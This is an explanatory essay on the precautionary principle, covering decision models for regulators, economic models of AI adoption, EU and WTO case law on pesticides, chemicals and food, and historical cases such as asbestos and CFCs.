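Scientists don't usually adjust their standards of evidence this way. In many fields they report an effect only if chance alone would produce such strong data less than 5% of the time. A regulator who applied this convention with d' = 1 would restrict 5% of harmless products and 26% of harmful ones. At the original cost ratio of 100, her mistakes would cost about 3,750, four times as much as under the formula. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a "patch" for this mismatch between the fixed conventions of science and the needs of policy.

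### Red, amber and green zones

With d' = 0.5, hardly any possible result from the available studies would lead the regulator to approve a sweetener. Kaivanto compares this to a red light. The regulator gains almost nothing by waiting for another study of the same quality, so she should not postpone a restriction because the science is unfinished. This is close to what the Rio Declaration says. In the green zone, hardly any available result would justify a restriction, and she can approve the product without waiting. In the amber zone, between red and green, the evidence can still change the decision, so she should wait and monitor.

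The regulator chooses how close to certainty the red and green zones must be. In one of Kaivanto's illustrations, a case is in the red zone only if the rule restricts more than about 99.6% of both harmless and harmful products. By that standard, the sweeteners with d' = 0.5 are in the red zone and those with d' = 1 are in the amber zone.

People who agree on the science can still disagree about the zone. With d' = 0.5, the sweeteners move from red to green if wrongful approval is only twice as harmful as wrongful restriction, instead of 100 times. Distrust of science makes such disagreements worse. Someone who thinks the studies show nothing (d' = 0) can go only by the expected harms, so even a small difference between them will lead to a firm demand for a ban or for free sale.

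Kaivanto links the green zone to the innovation principle, which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. Under this principle, lawmakers should assess how their rules affect innovation. The weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible because both follow from the same formula. The principles conflict when their supporters refuse any trade-off. For instance, assigning an infinite loss to wrongful approval makes B zero, so the regulator must restrict the product regardless of the study results.

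To use the formula, the regulator must also specify the measure she is considering, since banning a harmless product costs more than putting a warning label on it. She must count any harm the measure itself causes. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer, for example, manufacturers switched to substitutes, some of which were toxic to laboratory animals or contributed to global warming. Including such harms raises B and makes a red light less likely. This partly answers Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle leaves out the dangers of precaution itself. Even in the red zone, Kaivanto would have the regulator adopt a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, and choose the one with the largest net benefit.

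The model's main weakness is that it needs numbers people dispute. Companies and consumer groups will rarely agree on how harmful a wrongful approval would be, and the formula provides no way to resolve their disagreement. The model also needs a list of the harms a product could cause, which is why Kaivanto doubts that it can justify supervised trials of general-purpose AI.

### The value of waiting

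A regulator in the amber zone has to decide whether to keep the product off the market while she waits. The standard analysis comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from similar work the economist Claude Henry published the same year. The typical case was a plan to develop wilderness. A government that preserves the land now can still develop it later, but once it has developed the land it cannot get the wilderness back.

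The same reasoning applies to a product that yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. If the regulator releases it now, the expected value is

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

This is more than zero, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour release. But suppose research during the first period will show whether the product is harmful. If the regulator waits, she loses the first period's benefit but releases the product only if it is harmless:

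0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is therefore better, even though she judges each option by its average outcome and gives risk no extra weight. With these values, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 7%. If she ignored the research, she would release the product whenever that chance was below about 13%.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, acknowledged that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had left out the prospect of learning and used the expected value of future benefits. He also showed that the model is mathematically equivalent to one economists use for business investment, in which a company can gain by keeping the option to build a factory later. In both models, waiting has this extra value only if the decision-maker learns something by doing so. If the regulator waits and learns nothing, the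 product has only one period left to yield benefits, and releasing it is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so she would never release it and waiting would be worth zero.

Imperfect research can still be worth waiting for. If a study never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses the harm, it must detect at least 71% of harmful products for waiting to be better than immediate release. A regulator who demands "more research" without asking what it could find may therefore give up benefits and gain little in return.

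Precautionary measures can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of investment in equipment that serves only one purpose. If a ban forces companies to build special factories for a substitute and the original product turns out to be harmless, the companies cannot get their money back. The risk of that loss gives the government a reason to delay the ban.

The prospect of better science can also weaken the case for early action when damage builds up gradually. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied substances such as carbon dioxide, whose damage depends on total use over time. They contrasted a "learn then act" strategy with "act then learn". In their model, the prospect of better research has two opposite effects on how much people should use now:

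- People can later adjust their use to the actual danger. They expect to be better off and can afford to use more now.
- Their later use, and so their exposure to the risk, depends more on what the research finds. This makes the future more uncertain, and careful people use less now to prepare for it.

For small risks, the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Both terms have exact definitions. If u(c) is the utility of consuming an amount c, absolute risk aversion is −u''/u' and absolute prudence is −u'''/u''. Economists often use the function u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for which the condition becomes

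(γ + 1)/c > 2γ/c, or γ < 1

Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well not hold. In a simulation by Gollier and colleagues with γ = 0.5, better research reduced the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if the pollution was permanent. With γ = 2 and removable pollution, better research increased the best level of early consumption.

Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, connected this work more closely to option value and again found that economic theory justifies the precautionary principle only under certain conditions. Irreversibility is the stronger argument for the principle because it applies even to a risk-neutral regulator, but the argument still requires research that can find the harm before people use the product.

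### When only use reveals the harm

Some harms appear only after many people have used a product for years. Suppose this is true of the product with the 10% chance of a loss of 150. Waiting is then worth zero, because the regulator will have learned nothing new by the second period. Releasing the product immediately is still worth 5, so the better choice is now to release it instead of waiting.

The case for release is even stronger if the harm stops when the product is withdrawn. Suppose half of the loss would occur in each period, and the first period of use shows whether the product is harmful. The regulator can release it now and withdraw it if necessary, which is worth

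0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 75) = 11.5

This is better even than the 9 she could get by waiting for a perfect laboratory study.

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns about the danger. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns as time passes, however many industries use the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. If people initially put that chance at 10%, and think a coming disaster would take ten years on average to arrive, ten years without one reduce their estimate to about 4%. In this model, industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster will occur.

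The model also implies that if the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly. More capable AI does more damage when people misuse it, and the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest prohibiting the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough.

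Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced the assumption about learning. In his main model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. He compared this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without any adoption. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of early adoption, compared with a world without learning. In the table, an optimistic regulator is one who, on present evidence, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

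| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Faster | Slower for an optimistic regulator, often faster for a pessimistic one |
| Researchers can find harm in the lab | No change | Slower for an optimistic regulator, no change for a pessimistic one |

Much therefore depends on which harms a laboratory can find. Gans thinks laboratory testing suits medicines and many physical products, which work much the same in tests as in ordinary life. It works less well when harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have wider effects once millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses of a technology before it is widely used. Both claims are plausible for some harms, so a regulator may need to test for some dangers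 before release and monitor others afterwards.

A small trial could combine early learning with limited damage, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends such experiments. Suppose the regulator first allows sales to a tenth of consumers, so the first period's benefit and any loss are a tenth as large. If the trial is certain to reveal the harm, it is worth

0.9 × (1 + 10) + 0.1 × (1 − 15) = 8.5

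This is much better than full release. But if the chance of discovering the harm is also only a tenth, as in Gans's model, a trial without problems lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm only from 10% to about 9%. A full release in the second period is worthwhile only if that estimate is below 6.7%. Small trials are therefore much more useful for detecting harms that appear quickly among a few users than for detecting rare or slow ones.

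The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Waiting helps with the first half of the dilemma only if research can reveal the effects early. Collingridge recommended addressing the second half by introducing technologies in small steps and designing them to be cheap to change. Gans similarly suggests publicly funding alternative types of AI, so that there is something to switch to if the dominant type proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons locked the industry into designs that were not the safest or most efficient. Eguiluz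 and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, present the EU's AI Act as an answer to the dilemma because it aims to act early and remain flexible. Whether it succeeds depends on how quickly regulators can revise their rules when evidence arrives.

### Weitzman's theorem

All these calculations use a finite figure for the worst loss. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that without one, the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

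The theorem depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they become worse. Suppose each disaster on an endless list is ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also 20 times less likely, it adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If each is only 5 times less likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A probability distribution has a "fat tail" if the chance of an outcome falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme, which in Weitzman's definition means more slowly than exponentially.

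Weitzman argued that fat tails are normal for unprecedented disasters because people have to estimate the chance of extreme events from limited data on ordinary ones. The true spread of outcomes may be much wider than those data suggest. For climate change, he combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles with an allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated about a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within roughly two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

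William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, showed that a fat tail alone is not enough. In the simplified version in Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the harm of having only a very small amount c to live on grows in proportion to c^(1−α), where α is above 1 and measures aversion to risk. The probability of such poverty is proportional to c^k, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

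α < k + 2

It is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1. Nordhaus examined records of past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply. This evidence is useful, but it comes from disasters that societies survived, and Weitzman was concerned with worse ones.

Nordhaus also objected to treating the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. If it were, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. People do not behave like this; they accept small risks of death every day. Weitzman did not want an infinite answer either, so he gave the survival of civilisation a very large but finite value, much as economists do for a human life when they assess safety rules.

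As with any assumed worst case, the choice of this value largely determines the result. In the example where each disaster is only 5 times less likely than the one before, counting thirteen disasters instead of ten makes the worst loss 1,000 times larger and the expected loss about 8 times larger. This may persuade the regulator to adopt a measure she had considered too expensive.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies. Even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, that would be no reason to spend money on a defence that could not stop the largest ones. A regulator needs an estimate of how much a measure would reduce the loss, which the theorem doesn't provide.

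These objections defeat the idea that a fat tail justifies unlimited spending, but part of Weitzman's argument still holds. Nordhaus accepted that extreme events can matter a great deal even when the expected loss is finite. For example, an engineer who writes a building code only for once-a-century earthquakes should check whether planning for a thousand-year earthquake would change the code. According to the philosopher Corey Dethier, Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities decision-makers should consider at all.

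A newer model deals with possibilities that nobody can describe. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), the decision-maker lists the outcomes she can name and adds one category for everything else. She gives this category a weight and assumes a minimum amount by which the safer option would do better in it. She should then choose the safer option if

weight × minimum advantage of the safer option > expected advantage of the riskier option in the listed outcomes

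Suppose free sale of the sweetener is 5 points better than a ban across the listed outcomes, after weighting, and surprises have a weight of 0.1. The regulator should ban the sweetener if she believes a ban would be more than 50 points better if a surprise occurred. The model counts unknown dangers without treating them as infinitely bad, but the regulator has no data for estimating the weight of surprises or how much better a ban would be if one occurred.

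## How EU and trade law limit precautionary measures

If a regulator restricts the sweetener, the manufacturer can ask the EU courts to annul the restriction, and a country that exports sweetened food can challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Commission's 2000 Communication describes when an authority may take a precautionary measure and what conditions the measure must meet. It is only guidance, but the EU courts have largely adopted it.

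### When an authority may act

The principle applies once someone has identified a possible harm and a scientific evaluation could not determine the risk with enough certainty. It applies to the sweetener because the two rat studies conflict. A rumour that the sweetener causes headaches would not be enough.

The evaluation must also give reasonable grounds for concern that the product could keep the authority from achieving its chosen level of protection. Two governments can therefore reach different decisions from the same studies if one has chosen a higher level of protection.

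Even then, the authority doesn't have to restrict anything. If it only funds a study or issues a warning, companies have less to challenge, because neither necessarily has binding legal effect.

### The six conditions for a measure

The Commission set six conditions for precautionary measures. It applies the same conditions to all risk management, so an authority must still meet them when the science is uncertain.

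| Condition | Requirement | Example for the sweetener |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk | A maximum amount in soft drinks, if this protects people as well as a ban would |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable cases get the same treatment | The same maximum for imported and domestic drinks |
| Consistency | The measure resembles existing ones for similar products with well-understood risks | No ban if older sweeteners with similar effects only have a maximum |
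| Costs and benefits | The authority compares acting with not acting, in the short and long term | Lost sales and choice against possible liver disease |
| Review | The authority reconsiders the measure as the science develops | A new decision after a third rat study |
| Responsibility for evidence | The measure can specify who must supply the missing data | The manufacturer pays for the third study |

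To meet the first condition, an authority should consider milder measures such as tighter controls, provisional limits or advice to the people most at risk. A ban is still lawful if nothing else would work. The authority must also consider harm that may not appear for ten or twenty years, because it can prevent such harm only by reducing exposure now.

The comparison of costs and benefits should include an economic analysis where possible, as well as factors such as whether the public would accept the measure. Following earlier court rulings, the Commission gave public health more weight than economic interests.

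Consistency is probably the hardest condition to apply, since the authority has to decide which well-understood risk a poorly understood one resembles.

Under the review condition, measures can stay in force as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high for society to accept. If nobody does the research, they could remain indefinitely, so it matters a great deal who has to produce the evidence.

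### The burden of proof

For products that need prior approval, such as the sweetener, the burden of proof is on the company. Until officials can evaluate the health risk with sufficient certainty, they may authorise the product only for use in tests.

Other products can go on sale without permission. If people suspect that a new kind of toy is harmful, an authority can shift the burden of proof to its manufacturer as part of a precautionary measure, but the Commission did not want this to be a general rule.

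Its only explanation, a brief one, was that deciding case by case would let companies with a financial interest in a product pay for the research voluntarily. A general reversal of the burden of proof would also have been hard to reconcile with its warning against aiming at zero risk, because every manufacturer would have had to prove the safety of products that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Pfizer and the antibiotics in animal feed

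The EU courts set out in 2002 how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. In December 1998 the Council had banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would develop resistance that would spread to humans and make related medicines useless against dangerous diseases, but nobody had proved that this happened.

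Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, and Alpharma was a major producer of another, bacitracin zinc. Both companies sued, accusing the EU institutions of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, dismissed both cases. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reprints the court's press release.

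The judges required some probability of harm and a scientific assessment as thorough as the urgency of the matter allows. They ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", a phrase that *Precautionary principle: new developments in the case law* quotes from the judgment, but they did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real or that the effects would be serious. They put no number on the probability, which leaves a wide range between conjecture and proof.

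The judges also let the Council depart from the advice of the EU's scientific committee, which had found too little evidence of a risk from virginiamycin and had not recommended withdrawing it. They held that politicians, who bear the responsibility, may depart from such advice to protect human health, but must first carefully and impartially examine all the relevant facts, including the committee's reasoning.

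The Council had not consulted the committee at all about bacitracin zinc. The judges accepted this because enough was already known about other antibiotics of the same class. The ruling would help a regulator who has good data on several similar sweeteners but little on a new one.

### Bayer and the neonicotinoids

Bayer's case concerned products that were already on the market. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. In January 2013 EFSA reported many gaps in the data and high acute risks to honeybees from several uses, for example through dust from treated seeds. That May the Commission banned most uses of three neonicotinoids on about 100 crops, including maize and oilseed rape, and all use by amateur gardeners. Bayer and another manufacturer, Syngenta, lost their challenges in the General Court in 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union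 dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

Bayer argued that the Commission should have waited for a fuller assessment and given the company time to fill the gaps. The judges replied that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle applies only when the science is uncertain. They also held that the Commission did not have to wait for studies in progress.

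The courts also rejected Bayer's claim that restricting an approved substance requires stronger proof than refusing a new one. The Commission needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still meets the approval criteria. The company must then show that it does. Approval therefore gives a company limited security, because the burden of proof can return to it at any time.

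The dispute over spraying leaves shows where the judges drew the line between a reasonable assumption and a hypothetical one. EFSA had assessed only treated seeds and granules, but the Commission banned most leaf spraying too. It offered two explanations of how spraying could cause similar risks:

- Spray falls on the soil, and the roots take it up and spread it through the plant. The judges accepted this as a reasonable assumption.
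- The insecticide moves downwards through the plant from the leaves. The General Court rejected this because the studies on both sides were weak.

The first explanation was enough to uphold the ban on spraying.

Neither side knew how often amateur gardeners misused the products. In one survey, 34% of respondents read pesticide labels only sometimes or never. The judges considered this sufficient because nobody checks on amateurs and the substances are highly toxic to bees.

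The judges asked much less of the Commission on costs and benefits. The Commission had summarised an industry study of the economic effects in an annex to an internal note, and it admitted that it had no complete overview of alternative products. The General Court considered this enough because precise calculations are usually impossible under uncertainty, and the Court of Justice agreed. An authority must know and consider the main consequences of acting and not acting, but it doesn't need anything like the formal models that economists have proposed.

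The Commission can open a review of an approval at any time, even without new scientific findings, but it still needs solid evidence to impose restrictions. According to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021), a Bayer spokesperson complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, which is largely true only of opening a review.

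### Titanium dioxide

In August 2025 the Court of Justice enforced limits on this freedom in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, cosmetics and medicines. The Commission had classified it as a suspected human carcinogen in 2020, relying on an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Suppliers and users sued, and the General Court annulled the classification in 2022. The Commission and France appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals.

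Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that one study was decisive for ECHA's opinion. ECHA's experts had interpreted that study without properly considering the density of the particles. The judges called this a manifest error, a mistake serious enough to make the conclusion implausible. The Commission had made the same error by relying on the opinion. Following an expert agency therefore does not protect the Commission if the agency is wrong, which also matters for decisions such as the ban on bisphenol A.

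The appeal judges' one criticism of the General Court was that it had said which density ECHA should have used. EU judges may find that experts overlooked something important, but they may not work out the correct scientific answer themselves. The distinction is fine, because it is hard to show that a figure is wrong without some idea of what it should have been.

### Repeated extensions of pesticide approvals

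In November 2025 environmental groups won three cases against the Commission for being too lenient. The EU approves a pesticide's active substance for at most 10 years and can renew the approval for up to 15. If an approval would expire before officials finish reassessing the substance, the Commission can extend it temporarily. The groups challenged the fifth extension for boscalid, the sixth for dimoxystrobin and the fourth for glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller.

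The General Court held that an extension must be exceptional and last only as long as the reassessment requires, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Plant protection products* (2025). The Commission must estimate the time needed in each case and may not routinely grant a series of short extensions.

An extension is also lawful only if the delay is beyond the manufacturer's control. In the glyphosate case, *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), the Commission argued that the manufacturers' application was complete and on time, and that requests for further data were normal. The General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had never examined whether poor data from the manufacturers had contributed to the delay. Without this check, a company could keep its product on the market longer by submitting inadequate studies.

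The ruling did not take glyphosate off the market, because the Commission had already renewed its approval until December 2033. The ruling's main effect should be on later extensions. In May 2026 Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, the environmental organisation that had brought the dimoxystrobin case, complained in *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* that the Commission now gave reasons for each extension but still granted extensions systematically.

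### Cypermethrin

PAN Europe won again in December 2025, over the renewal of the insecticide cypermethrin. EFSA had identified four critical areas of concern in 2018. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, lists high risks to aquatic organisms, honeybees, and insects and similar animals outside the treated fields. The Commission still renewed the approval in 2021, with conditions meant to reduce these risks, and later refused PAN Europe's request to reconsider.

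The Court of Justice annulled parts of that refusal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the Commission has several duties when it renews an approval:

- It needs good reasons to depart from EFSA's assessment, such as measures that would reduce the risk enough.
- It must establish that at least one use is safe under realistic conditions, and cannot leave this to the member states. PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* criticises the Commission for assuming a 99% cut in spray drift.
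- It may not renew the approval first and collect compulsory data afterwards.
- It must make sure that at least one product containing the substance has no long-term toxicity. Separate data on each ingredient are not enough, because the ingredients may interact.

Neither EFSA nor the member state in charge of the assessment had examined a long-term problem, so the Commission inferred that there was none. The judges rejected this, holding that under the precautionary principle nobody may presume a pesticide harmless.

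The ruling did not itself withdraw the approval. About seven months later the Commission opened a new review of cypermethrin, which stayed on the market in the meantime. PAN Europe calls this unacceptable in *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*. When a court annuls an unlawful decision, the Commission still has to make a new one, which can take a long time.

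### Do the rulings conflict?

Different sides won these cases, but in all of them the judges checked whether the authority had examined the important evidence and applied the legal test correctly. Manufacturers successfully challenged a strict decision on titanium dioxide but not the one on neonicotinoids, and environmental groups successfully challenged lenient decisions on several other pesticides.

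Doubt also has different consequences under different laws. A pesticide may stay on the market only if it meets the approval criteria, so missing data count against it. In the titanium dioxide case, the Commission had to support its own claim that there was enough evidence to suspect the substance of causing cancer. The claim failed when the main study turned out to be unreliable for this purpose.

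The precautionary principle also does not by itself oblige the Commission to ban anything. The General Court held this in its 2024 judgment on cypermethrin, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024). The Court of Justice later overturned other parts of that judgment. An environmental group therefore has a better chance in court if it can show that the Commission broke a specific rule on approvals.

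The cypermethrin judgment requires the Commission to have fuller data before it renews an approval, but the judgments on extensions give it less freedom to keep a product on the market while it waits for that data. It can comply with both by insisting on complete applications from the start, or by letting approvals expire when the data do not arrive. Either would put more pressure on manufacturers. The neonicotinoid ruling makes it easier for the Commission to act quickly against a suspected danger, but not to keep a product on the market.

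### World trade law and the beef hormones dispute

An EU measure that EU courts uphold may still break international trade rules. The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as unsafe food and pests. Governments may choose their own level of protection, even one higher than international standards provide, but they must normally have sufficient scientific evidence for their measures.

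Article 5.7 contains an exception for provisional measures. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, derived four conditions from it in a case about Japanese restrictions on agricultural products:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information available.
3. It tries to obtain the additional information needed for a more objective risk assessment.
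4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet all four conditions. Suppose a country bans imports of food containing the sweetener because of the two conflicting rat studies. It may meet the first two conditions at first, but the ban becomes unlawful if the country then makes no effort to obtain better data. Under EU approval law, by contrast, the regulator can wait for the company to do the research.

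The length of a reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the information is to get. The Commission interprets the period as tied to scientific progress rather than a fixed deadline, but accepts that governments should not use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse long delays.

The best-known dispute began when the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted several of the EU's arguments. It found that a risk assessment need not be quantitative or establish a minimum degree of risk, and that disagreement among qualified scientists can indicate uncertainty. It also recognised that responsible governments often act with precaution when lives may be at stake.

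The EU still lost, because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. It had not defended the ban as a provisional measure under Article 5.7, and the Appellate Body ruled that a general precautionary principle did not excuse it from the assessment requirement. A government that relies on uncertainty in a food dispute is therefore much safer if it calls its measure provisional and keeps looking for evidence.

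Other treaties are less demanding. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments agreed in January 2000, allows a country to restrict imports of living genetically modified organisms (GMOs) even without scientific certainty about their effects.

### A study of 15 laws and decisions

*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined whether EU institutions follow the Communication in practice. Garnett and Parsons searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and chose eight laws, three decisions by the Council or Commission and four court judgments. They rated each by the severity of the possible harm, the evidence required and the kind of action taken. An application counted as strong if little evidence was enough for a strict measure, and weak if the authority needed firm evidence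 of harm.

Garnett and Parsons rated three of the eight laws as strong, three as moderate and two as weak. The EU's directive on releasing GMOs, rated strong, requires a company to test its product satisfactorily in the field before putting it on the market. The directive on offshore oil and gas, rated weak, requires operators to reduce the risk of a major accident until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

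The seven decisions and judgments were more consistent. Five were rated weak and one weak to moderate. The exception was the judgment upholding the ban on British beef during the BSE crisis, which was rated moderate to strong because the disease could kill people.

Garnett and Parsons concluded that lawmakers had not followed the Communication consistently, while judges usually insisted on plausible evidence of harm. The full comparison of costs and benefits that the Commission had recommended was rare. Many measures were open to review, but nobody had specified what new evidence would justify a review or who had to produce it. These are serious gaps, because a provisional measure can easily become permanent if nobody is responsible for resolving the uncertainty.

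The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the researchers chose the cases for what they could illustrate, not at random. Syngenta funded the study and, along with Bayer, had sued the Commission over neonicotinoids. The researchers stated that the views were their own.

The contrast between lawmakers and judges may also reflect whether a restriction was national or EU-wide. Four of the five weak cases concerned restrictions that a single country wanted, such as a Dutch ban on adding vitamins to food unless the population needed them. National restrictions can block trade inside the EU, which gives EU institutions a reason to demand strong evidence. Judges more readily accepted restrictions that the EU itself imposed, such as those on British beef, antibiotics in feed and neonicotinoids.

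## What precautionary rules have prevented and what they have cost

Courts examine whether an authority had good grounds for a restriction when it acted, not whether the restriction later did any good. Some researchers have tried to find out whether restrictions worked, but most have studied collections of past mistakes, so their results depend heavily on how they chose the cases.

### Asbestos and the cost of acting late

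The best-known collection of case studies is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts to trace the first warnings about 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs, and to describe how people used the warnings and what the consequences cost.

Asbestos is a fireproof mineral fibre that manufacturers put into insulation, textiles and brake linings. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, follow its history mainly in Britain:

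| Year | Evidence | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports that asbestos dust injures workers' lungs | None |
| 1906 | A doctor describes a patient who said that all nine of his workmates had died, at about thirty | A government inquiry leaves asbestos off the list of industrial diseases |
| 1930 | A government study finds the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the job | Dust rules from 1931, for parts of manufacturing only |
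| 1955 | Long-serving workers turn out to have ten times the normal risk of lung cancer | No compensation for lung cancer for another 30 years |
| 1960 | South African doctors link asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, sometimes after only months of exposure | Stricter rules in 1969, which still ignore cancer |
| 1998 | | A complete ban, followed by an EU-wide one |

Some companies took the early reports more seriously. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

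One reason for the delay was that asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. Factories usually became less dusty during that time, so employers could say that the sick had worked under the old conditions and that the new ones were safe. Nobody could disprove this for decades, and by then the factories had changed again.

Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over about 35 years, which now looks far too low. World Commerce Review's *Asbestos* gives about 90,000 deaths a year, based on estimates for 2019. That is roughly eight times the yearly average implied by their higher figure. The EU has more members than it did then, and smoking makes it hard to say which lung cancers asbestos caused, but the older forecast clearly did not exaggerate the danger.

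A study for Greenpeace, which campaigned against asbestos, estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The estimate leaves out what people would have lost, since asbestos insulation prevented fires and asbestos brake linings prevented accidents. However, substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s and for some much earlier.

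By 1965 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. The Dutch figures therefore measure losses from ignoring a known danger, and ordinary prevention would have been enough to avoid them. The argument for precaution rests on the years before 1930, when inspectors and doctors had credible reports but nobody had done a systematic study. Dust extraction and a proper record of workers' deaths would have cost little compared with the losses that followed.

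Even well-established evidence did not always lead to a ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989, but a manufacturer backed by trade associations defeated the rule in court, partly by arguing that the rule would save very few lives for what it cost. According to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*, the country had only partial bans for decades afterwards.

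The 2001 collection cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because every hazard in it was real. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency also accepted that nobody could have foreseen some of the harm, so regulators could not have taken precautions against it.

The ozone layer is a rare case in which governments acted fairly early. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments agreed to cut them in 1987. This prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to UN Environment Programme figures cited in slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network. These figures depend on assumptions about how much CFC use would otherwise have grown, but preventing even a small fraction of these cases would be a large benefit.

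### The 88 alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases of allegedly needless regulation, mostly from a few books by critics of environmental policy. Two of them presented the results in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

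They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had actually imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The full list in Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
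| Nobody regulated | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

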